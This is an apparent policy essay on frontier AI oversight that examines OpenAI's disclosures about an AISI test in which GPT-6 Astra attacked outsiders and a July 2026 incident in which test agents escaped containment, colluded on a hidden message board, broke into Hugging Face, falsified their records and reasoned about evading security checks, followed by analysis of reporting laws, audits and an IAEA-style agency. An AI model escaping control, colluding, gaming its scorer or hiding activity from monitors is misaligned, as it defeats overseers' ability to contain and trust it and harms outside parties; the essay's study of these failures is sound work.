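The public first learned of the institute's Astra result from OpenAI's system card, published on 3 September. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) followed 25 days later. OpenAI was fairly candid in the card, where it reported the 60 attacks, gave examples and described the test's limits. But it put the result deep in the card and left it out of the opening summary, where it claimed that Astra was better at staying within scope. Readers learned only from the institute's report that Sol had done better on the same test.

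A company's summary of outside tests can be accurate and still leave out the most important comparison. Agreeing to let the tester publish its own results on release day would largely solve this, with a short delay only for details that could help attackers.

The company also helps decide whether a test happens. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations", and OpenAI chose those organizations itself. A company can also refuse access, as Anthropic reportedly did for Claude Mythos 5.1. SB 53 permits a refusal, but under the EU Code's rule on outside evaluation, the AI Office could ask Anthropic who tested the model instead and on what terms.

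Those terms vary a great deal. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can send prompts and read answers, with little background information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
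| 2 | Some view of the model's internal workings, and substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
| 3 | Full access to the internals, including further training, and comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the test |

More access mainly reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability. An evaluator who can read the model's reasoning may be able to tell a refusal from a failure, and one who can train the model further can check whether an ability is hidden. The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues believe each of their levels matches one of the standards the Code allows. If they are right, companies could offer very different amounts of access and all claim to follow the Code. A system card should therefore give the level of access along with the result, because outside testers' failure to find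 a problem means much less after three days of prompting than after a month of access to the model's internals.

Companies have legitimate reasons to be careful about giving testers deep access. It could expose trade secrets or methods for defeating safeguards, and it takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and on-site document rooms, which other industries already use. These measures would address many of the security objections, but they wouldn't give testers a right to access.

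### Why a poor result is rarely a breach

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act sets a maximum rate at which a model may misbehave in a test. OpenAI committed to keep remaining risk at "acceptable" levels, and it can argue that its filters and monitoring achieve this even if the model without them sometimes attacks outsiders. The institute's 12% attack rate would be strong evidence that OpenAI broke its framework if the company had promised to release only models that attack outsiders in fewer than 1% of such runs. For the Attorney General, the missing risk tiers in Astra's system card are a more promising lead than the 60 attacks.

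The attacks don't count as a critical safety incident in California either, because the institute's simulation was a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A false-statement case would also be hard. The state would have to show that "most aligned model" was a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and that OpenAI lacked reasonable grounds for it. OpenAI had several favourable tests of its own and published the unfavourable one beside them.

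In the EU, the result could matter even if OpenAI broke no promise, because the company has to assess and reduce its models' serious risks. OpenAI knew about the attacks before it released Astra, so the AI Office could ask what it changed in response and whether it tested the model again with the filters on. A poor answer would be better evidence of a breach than the test score.

The legal position would change if a company received a bad result and then denied it, or omitted it where the law required disclosure. Suppose a tester reports 60 attacks on Monday, and on Thursday the company states in its published card that outside testers found none. An investigator would need only the tester's dated report and the card to show that the statement was false. The tester could supply the report, unless its contract forbade it, so the investigator wouldn't have to wait for the company's records.

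## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: the company's account, the outside inquiry and the reporting laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published accounts of the attack over five weeks, so readers have a rare chance to see what a company's early accounts left out by comparing them with its later ones. California said the intrusion fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, which shows how little the law required.

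### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports that an AI agent broke into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models did it during a test of their hacking ability |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that the models also used four accounts on four other services |
| 29 July | OpenAI says METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, will examine the models' behaviour |
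| 5 August | At a security conference, OpenAI describes the agents' secret message board and events going back to May |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish separate reports |

OpenAI (2026) published the first account one day after it had linked its agents to the breach. It said the models had reached the internet, used stolen credentials and entered Hugging Face's servers while OpenAI had some safeguards switched off for the test, but it gave no dates for the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail by 24 July and that OpenAI promised a technical report without saying when it would appear.

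One sentence in OpenAI's first account, from July, could easily have made readers think that the company caught the attack while it was happening. OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true, but the August report shows that the alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it. On 17 July, OpenAI had even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

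OpenAI also used the July updates to correct its description of the main model from "pre-release", which suggested a coming product, to a research prototype it had never meant to release.

The August technical report revealed that OpenAI had missed several warnings. OpenAI writes that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and its message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and the events that led to the intrusion began the next day.

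The same report disclosed that agents had gone on to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July.

OpenAI published a shorter account for general readers on the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Its timeline lists 16 events but omits the alert of 27 June. The company writes that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. That may well be true, but according to the technical report, responders had come across the board eight days earlier. Someone who read only the shorter account would think that just one team had seen the board before the attack.

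OpenAI writes in the technical report that early warning signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it writes that they "should have". The summary comes much closer to admitting fault, and the wording matters more now that California's Attorney General has sued the company.

Forlini (2026) says in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the technical report still lacked the prompt OpenAI gave the agents, any code, and the messages the agents left for one another before the attack. The claim about the messages is slightly too strong, since the report quotes one from May and the summary quotes several from July. But Hugging Face, the victim, had published more technical evidence than OpenAI.

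A larger gap is that outsiders know far less about the other incidents than about this one. In its 28 July update, OpenAI mentioned "a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations" and said it had found nothing else of similar severity or scale. Yet the Attorney General's complaint mentions more than 80 losses of control during testing. Most of those cases may have been trivial, but outsiders know too little about them to tell.

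### The terms of the outside inquiry

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had communicated through the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI wrote in July that the models carried out the attack to get the solutions to their test. METR's researchers concluded instead that the models could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI accepted much of this in August, though it still described the search for solutions as a main cause. A company reporting an incident within days may therefore get the explanation wrong without hiding anything.

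The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in late July METR set out what a thorough investigation would need. OpenAI then gave METR considerably less, although this was better than what outside testers usually get.

| What METR wanted | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
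| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers "in some depth" |
| Searches of training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits |

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The parties agreed on seven questions. One of these, which OpenAI had asked for, was whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. They left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs.

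Because of these limits, the researchers did not examine the most awkward facts: the message boards in May, the decision to let the June run continue, and what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July. We know about these because OpenAI disclosed them, which is to its credit, but nobody outside the company has publicly verified that its account is complete.

The same is true of OpenAI's most reassuring claim, that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running. The company also says that during its investigation it used hindsight to improve its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. If the claim rests on those improved monitors, they were tested on the same incident that was used to improve them, which is weaker evidence that they would catch a new one.

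An inquiry's findings can depend heavily on what the company hands over. On the first visit OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts, then roughly 200 more. METR suspected that these held only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI checked and put the share at about 30%. OpenAI then invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of which they already had. Only on this third visit did they learn that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. If the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned, its report would have missed the falsification.

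OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public. It limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had more than 100. Its feedback also led the researchers to change the structure, emphasis and tone in places. METR states at the front of the published report that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

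That statement is useful, and other inquiries should copy it. But it covers only information that the researchers had seen and that was relevant to the questions they had agreed to answer.

Some critics said that a report the company could redact shouldn't be called independent. They pointed out that OpenAI could also have ended the arrangement or refused access in future. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

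The critics are right about the incentives, though the published report doesn't read like one that OpenAI controlled. The researchers described the limits of their data, disagreed with the company about motive and reported their own conflict of interest. The narrow scope was probably worse for readers than the redactions, because readers can see a redaction and ask about it, but they can't see which questions were excluded.

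The inquiry also relied on one of the models that took part in the attack, which would be a weakness even if the company were perfectly neutral. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the researchers had that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read most of them. METR found that Sol made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. Using a competitor's model would reduce this worry, but OpenAI would have to send that competitor its most sensitive records.

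### Whether anyone had to report it

OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident voluntarily. Within days, Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California's law arguably did not require the company to tell the state anything. The laws in New York and Illinois, neither of which has taken effect, define a "critical safety incident" the same way.

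| Law | In force in July 2026? | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | One of four critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, from January 2027 | The same four | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No, from January 2027 | The same four | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August | A "serious incident" that causes certain kinds of harm | "Without undue delay", with deadlines of 2 to 15 days in the Code of Practice |

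Three of the four categories in the state laws require actual harm, such as injury or death, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the intrusion clearly met all three of its conditions. The August reports somewhat change that assessment.

One legal condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR later found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts and many examples of agents reasoning about how to avoid automated security checks, including OpenAI's. The falsified entries were small experiments aimed mostly at the test's scorer, and the scorer may not count as a control. Avoiding security checks fits the legal wording fairly well.

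The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The intrusion arguably meets this condition too, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception.

The remaining condition is that the incident shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest to satisfy, because the incident caused limited financial harm and fell far short of the deaths or billion-dollar damage that the laws address. OpenAI has since called the intrusion a "warning shot" and written that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents. Those statements would support an argument that the condition was met, but they don't settle it, because today's models could be capable of causing such incidents without this one having shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

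California nevertheless said the hack did not meet the threshold, as Pho reported in September. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. The state's position is defensible given the last condition, but the case for a report looks stronger now than it did in July.

The deadline exposes a flaw in the definition, because a company may have to decide whether deception occurred before anyone has done the work that would reveal it. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a report would have been due by 4 August, but METR did not confirm the falsified records until its third visit, on 15 and 16 August. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting law should produce such information rather than require a company to have it already.

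Even a compulsory report would have revealed little, because the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary, and California keeps the reports out of its public records. OpenAI's voluntary account was much fuller. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know, among other things, how long detection took and whether there had been earlier signs. The August report, published five weeks after the first disclosure, answers both questions.

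*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), published in Lawfare, argues that the intrusion was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the intrusion, and the office later formally requested more information.

The act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face intrusion fits best under harm to property or breaches of rights duties, because agents took control of production servers and obtained some private data. Even that classification is uncertain, because DLA Piper notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined.

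If OpenAI had stopped its agents as soon as they reached the internet, the incident would have fallen outside the definition because nobody would have suffered serious harm, even though the containment failure would have been just as informative. The act's research exemption could also matter. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale and powered about 5% of the agents, which gives the AI Office a firmer basis than if the research model had acted alone. The duty to report could therefore depend on which models a company happened to include in a test.

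The EU makes it easier to report doubtful cases. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. To reduce the burden, a company could send a short notice while it was still containing an incident and provide the details later. Regulators could adjust the list of reportable events as they learned which ones mattered. This seems clearly better than the present definition. It would produce more trivial reports, but a two-paragraph notice takes little work, and regulators could drop any category that proved uninformative.

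After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Newsom has signed two auditing laws and made recommendations in November, but these have not changed which incidents companies must report.

### Audits with access to private records

Under a better reporting rule, the company would still decide what had happened. The usual remedy is an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor relies on deep, secure access to information that isn't public.

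Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR examined one incident for six days and relied on OpenAI to select or search for most of the data, so its inquiry would rank near the bottom of that scale.

A third-party compliance review has the narrower purpose of checking whether a company follows its own safety framework. Outsiders could answer that question only in part for OpenAI, xAI and Google. A reviewer could, for example, have read the internal records behind OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.3-Codex. But the review can't hold a company to a stricter standard than its framework sets.

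Assessors can also work inside a company for longer, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes. The July case is a good reason to try this. An assessor with access to the security team's alerts might have seen the one on 27 June, 11 days before the events that led to the intrusion began, and asked why the run was continuing. METR arrived after the attack and needed three visits to get a nearly complete set of transcripts. But assessors who work beside a company's staff for a year may come to share its assumptions, so they would need to rotate and report to someone outside the company.

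### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. That was two days before OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Senate had passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. It therefore covers work inside the company, where the July incident happened.

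| Question | What SB 315 requires |
|---|---|
| Who needs an audit? | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million |
| How often? | Every year from 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of becoming a large developer |
| Who can do it? | An independent third party with expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict |
| What must the auditor judge? | Whether the company substantially complies with the act, and how good its internal controls are |
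| What can the auditor see? | All necessary materials, under the company's security and confidentiality rules |
| What does the public see? | A redacted audit report |

The details on timing, qualifications and the audit's subject come from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, those on access come from DLA Piper (2026), and the information on the duty to publish comes from the Illinois Senate Democrats. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

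This improves on California's law. The act requires a company to implement its safety framework, so an auditor checking compliance must also check whether the company did what it promised. The act sets the main subject of the audit, so a company can't limit it to one week in July. The auditor also has a right to the necessary records and doesn't need the company to invite it back.

An audit might still not have led to a report. An auditor at OpenAI could have found the June alert and criticised the controls that let the run continue. But Illinois uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as California, so the auditor might well have agreed that OpenAI had nothing to report. "Substantial" compliance also leaves room for argument about how many failures it allows.

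### Cost, independence and secrecy

The inquiry used about $400,000 of METR's computing credits in six days, plus the time of three researchers and the OpenAI staff who assembled data for them. The credits equal less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois would require to have an audit. A full audit would take longer, but cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the companies covered.

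Finding qualified auditors will be harder. Few people understand frontier models well enough, and many of them work for developers or depend on them for access. METR has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical support to the European AI Office. That experience makes it an obvious candidate, but it also means a dispute with one company could damage much of its other work.

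A legal duty to be audited removes part of this pressure, because the company can't punish a critical auditor by going without an audit. But it can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. The Illinois ban on financial conflicts doesn't remove the auditor's incentive to be lenient, since the company chooses its auditor. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar arrangement, according to DLA Piper. Having a regulator assign the auditor would be even simpler, if there were enough auditors to choose from.

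The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. The records of the July attack describe unpatched flaws, stolen credentials and ways of defeating security systems, so a careless auditor could give an attacker something close to a set of instructions. Companies also have trade secrets to protect from competitors. Some redaction is therefore necessary, and Illinois exempts certain information from its freedom-of-information law.

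The state could still insist that regulators be able to read the full audit report, and that the auditor, not the company, state publicly whether the redactions hide anything that affects its conclusions. METR's statement is a good model, but the auditor should also list the records it asked for and did not get.

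## Nuclear safeguards as a model for an international body

An auditor under the Illinois law would see one company's records on behalf of one state. Developers sell their models worldwide, and authorities in several places now hold different evidence about them. People who want an international body to combine this evidence often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has spent decades comparing what countries declare about their nuclear material with what its inspectors find.

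Nuclear safeguards are checks meant to detect a state that is turning civil nuclear material into weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material.

### From a declaration to a conclusion

A state first declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities. Plant operators keep the records, a national authority collects them, and the state reports every receipt, shipment and loss to the IAEA.

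Inspectors then check whether the books balance. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 108.5 kg, the unexplained difference is

100 + 400 − 390 − 108.5 = 1.5 kg.

Small differences are normal, because plutonium sticks to pipes and measurements are imperfect. To judge which losses matter, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", set at 8 kg for plutonium. The agency's glossary, quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, defines this as roughly the amount from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure allows for material lost during manufacture, but it is still a convention and arguably a high one, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg.

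Inspectors can use even an imperfect unit to work out how much checking is enough. If a store held 100 sealed containers, each with 1 kg of plutonium, the state would have to empty eight of them to take 8 kg. An inspector who opened 25 containers at random would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one empty. To detect the loss of a single kilogram with the same confidence, the inspector would have to open 91 containers.

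Inspectors count and weigh items of nuclear material, measure their radiation and send some samples to laboratories. Between visits, cameras and seals help show whether anyone has moved the material.

IAEA inspectors also take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths. Microscopic particles can show what a plant has handled, often even after cleaning. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but laboratory analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite images then showed two suspected waste sites that it had not declared. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit them, and in 1993 the IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council.

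The IAEA now buys commercial satellite images, reads scientific papers and trade data, and compares one state's reported exports with another's reported imports. Every year it draws a conclusion about each state, and the wording depends on how much it could check. If a state has accepted the fullest inspections, the IAEA may conclude that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful activities. Its 2024 conclusion for India, Israel and Pakistan covered only the items under safeguards, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. Its conclusion for China, France, Russia, the UK and the US covered only "selected facilities".

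AI testers could copy this practice by wording their findings to match the access they had.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the treaty and declared a nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The IAEA visited regularly and found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings they had been inspecting. The inspectors accounted for the declared weapons-usable fuel, though Iraq had planned to seize it.

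The inspectors had shown that Iraq's declaration was largely correct, but not that it was complete. The IAEA could ask to inspect undeclared places, but in practice it had concentrated on the material and sites states had declared.

The Additional Protocol of 1997 was the main response. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, certain research that uses no nuclear material, and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places and take environmental samples at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' notice if they are already on the site. The protocol is voluntary, and by about 2020 it was in force in 136 states, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements, according to an IAEA text published by the American Nuclear Society.

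In AI, released models are the equivalent of declared sites. OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, so a checker could have read every OpenAI system card that summer and learned nothing about it. Under an AI version of the Additional Protocol, companies would declare large models still in development and explain what they use them for. The traces the agents left on Hugging Face's servers, which OpenAI did not control, are a rough counterpart to environmental samples.

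### The Hiroshima reports

AI's closest equivalent to an international system of declarations comes from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023. It produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the framework through which organisations report how they follow the code.

The first version, launched in February 2025, had 39 questions under seven themes, including risk testing, information security and the labelling of AI-generated content. OECD (2026) announced a second version on 28 May 2026, which has a simpler format and distinguishes organisations that develop models from those that only use them. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and read how each describes it.

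Organisations filed 25 reports in 2025 and another 31 between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a preparatory school in Korea have reported under both versions. By 19 November, the OECD's published list had no report from the French developer Mistral, which had pledged one, or from any Chinese company. Chinese developers can't take part because the present rules require an organisation to come from a member of the OECD or of its AI partnership, or from a jurisdiction that has adopted the OECD's AI recommendation. The framework therefore excludes the companies behind Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, two models on which government testers have published results.

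The OECD does little verification under its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Staff confirm that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance" of its answers. The OECD may ask for unpublished supporting information, and it may remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate answers or acting contrary to its report. But somebody outside the OECD would normally have to discover the problem.

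The answers would be hard to check anyway. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Most organisations did not clearly separate practices already in place from those they were planning. They described safety evaluations but rarely gave figures such as error rates. Some developers of large models relied heavily on their own frameworks and system cards, so a checker looking for independent evidence in the Hiroshima reports would often find only what was in documents it already had. Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations say which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, who did the work and what they found. That would improve the reports without requiring the OECD to become an inspectorate.

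The reports overlap only partly with EU law. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* describes a mapping by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, which found that 80% of the new questions refer to requirements in the EU regime, and that 58% of those questions align with it strongly or partly. About 46% of all the new questions therefore align at least partly. The mapping compares only the questions, so a company could answer every one of them and still fall short of the EU's rules.

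### Calls for an AI agency

The United Nations has so far produced discussion and scientific advice. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries there to agree on how to "test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility". Governments also support a yearly scientific review of AI safety. The review's advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, but the review doesn't endorse any particular form of regulation.

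The demands became stronger in the autumn. A candidate to succeed Guterres called for AI regulation comparable to that for nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Guterres asked countries to take no more than a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). A call for a framework is much less than a draft treaty, and no treaty text that would create an AI inspectorate was widely known by early December, though governments may be discussing one privately.

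Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) call for countries to coordinate how they verify safety commitments, so that people can compare the results and follow them from year to year. Their report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, was written for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Contributors include staff of Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu as well as SaferAI, though the report does not represent the views of their employers or governments. This is modest evidence that some people in China's AI industry would accept the idea in principle.

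In the same report, Qiao and colleagues reviewed public information about 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. An international agency that relied on national regulators for incident reports might receive none from the other 17 or more.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a fuller plan that starts with national law. Developers would notify their governments before large training runs, and later submit risk assessments and open their data centres to audits. Regulators could eventually refuse to let a company release a model. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA promotes civil nuclear technology.

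Belfield would build the agency slowly out of the existing network of government testing institutes. It would run joint evaluations, agree on safeguards at summits and begin to monitor compliance, and would try out inspections of data centres only at the end. The OECD can only take an organisation's name off a web page, but under Belfield's plan a country without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced AI chips, which would give states a strong reason to join.

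Belfield argues that AI chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear goods. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), however, Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy calls an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control.

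Both views may be right, but about different stages. A data centre big enough to train a frontier model is very hard to hide. The finished model is a file, and once a developer publishes it, as Moonshot planned to do with Kimi K3, no agency can account for the copies. Inspections would therefore have to take place mostly before release.

### What would replace the 8 kilograms

Computing power is the best candidate for a unit that inspectors could measure, since California and the EU already use it to decide which models their laws cover. An inspector could ask a data centre to account for all of its chip time, somewhat as nuclear inspectors ask plants to account for their plutonium.

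Take an invented data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19. Reaching California's threshold would take

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Over a year, the same chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. A company could secretly train a model at California's threshold by concealing 8% of the chips' time, or at the EU's by concealing only 0.8%. To rule out a secret model at the EU's threshold, the inspector would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time.

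An auditor might be able to detect undeclared training runs without learning a company's secrets. Belfield describes a proposal in which the auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip was free, not what work it was doing.

Computing power is a flawed unit for safeguards because the amount needed to build a dangerous model isn't fixed. A kilogram of plutonium is as useful to a bomb-maker now as it was in 1970, but developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of computing. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms, or training distributed across many sites, weakened the link between computing power and capability.

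Chip accounting also has little to do with most of what companies promise in their frameworks. It could reveal a secret training run, but not whether Alder's filter blocks 95% of harmful requests or whether OpenAI assessed loss of control before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Test scores bear more directly on such promises, but they change with the tester's budget, the safeguards in place and whether the model treats the situation as a likely test. Inspectors can't use a test's score as a unit of measurement until countries agree on how to run the test.

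### Companies hold the evidence, under different laws

Nuclear operators hold the material and the records, but national governments are accountable to the IAEA for both. In AI, companies hold the test logs, and most governments have no right to see them. The United States presents a further difficulty because California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, and a US state can't sign a treaty. The federal government would have to join, even though much of the information would be collected under a California law that Congress may override.

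An international body could avoid part of this problem by checking regulators instead of companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how countries oversee their airlines and leaves the airlines to national authorities. Belfield's certification of national systems is similar. The nuclear system also has regional inspectors. Hiroshima for Peace notes that Euratom applies safeguards in EU countries in addition to the IAEA's, and that Argentina and Brazil inspect each other through a joint agency. The EU's AI Office could have a role like Euratom's, since it already has the power to demand documents and evaluate models.

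It is harder to see who would play that part in the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers. The IAEA inspects their nuclear facilities only selectively, because the treaty recognises them as two of the five nuclear-weapon states. They may well insist on similar privileges for AI, and an agency that could not inspect the leading developers would miss most of the risk.

Different legal duties would also make comparisons misleading. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face intrusion, which California did not consider reportable. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that even the EU's rules don't require an independent outside investigation. If an international body counted incident reports from each place, the totals would mostly reflect how each law defines an incident. The body would have to name the law behind each finding or persuade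 countries to adopt a common definition.

### What such a body could answer

Suppose governments created a small international office next year and gave it no right to enter a company or demand a document. It could still read everything that is public and ask national regulators for help. The table applies the five questions to that office.

| Question | From public material alone | What regulators would have to share |
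|---|---|---|
| Presence | Yes, for California's frameworks and transparency reports and for Hiroshima reports | The dates on which the AI Office received each Model Report |
| Content | Yes, for published documents, under one law at a time | The Model Reports themselves |
| Adherence | Only where a company made a precise promise and published the result | Model Reports, full audit reports and answers to information requests |
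| Accuracy | Only where an outside test measured what the company claimed | Test logs, and what the company told other regulators |
| Completeness | Hardly ever | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and whistleblowers' evidence |

The office could check presence and content by saving a dated copy of every framework and system card, noting each change, and publishing the list of requirements it used. The Midas Project already does some of this for a handful of companies. An official archive would cover more countries and make it harder for a company to remove a commitment without anyone noticing.

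However, a smaller share of the evidence may be public in future. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that reviewed the disclosures of 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour disclosure "behind closed doors". An international office limited to public texts would then have less evidence to work with, though regulators might receive more.

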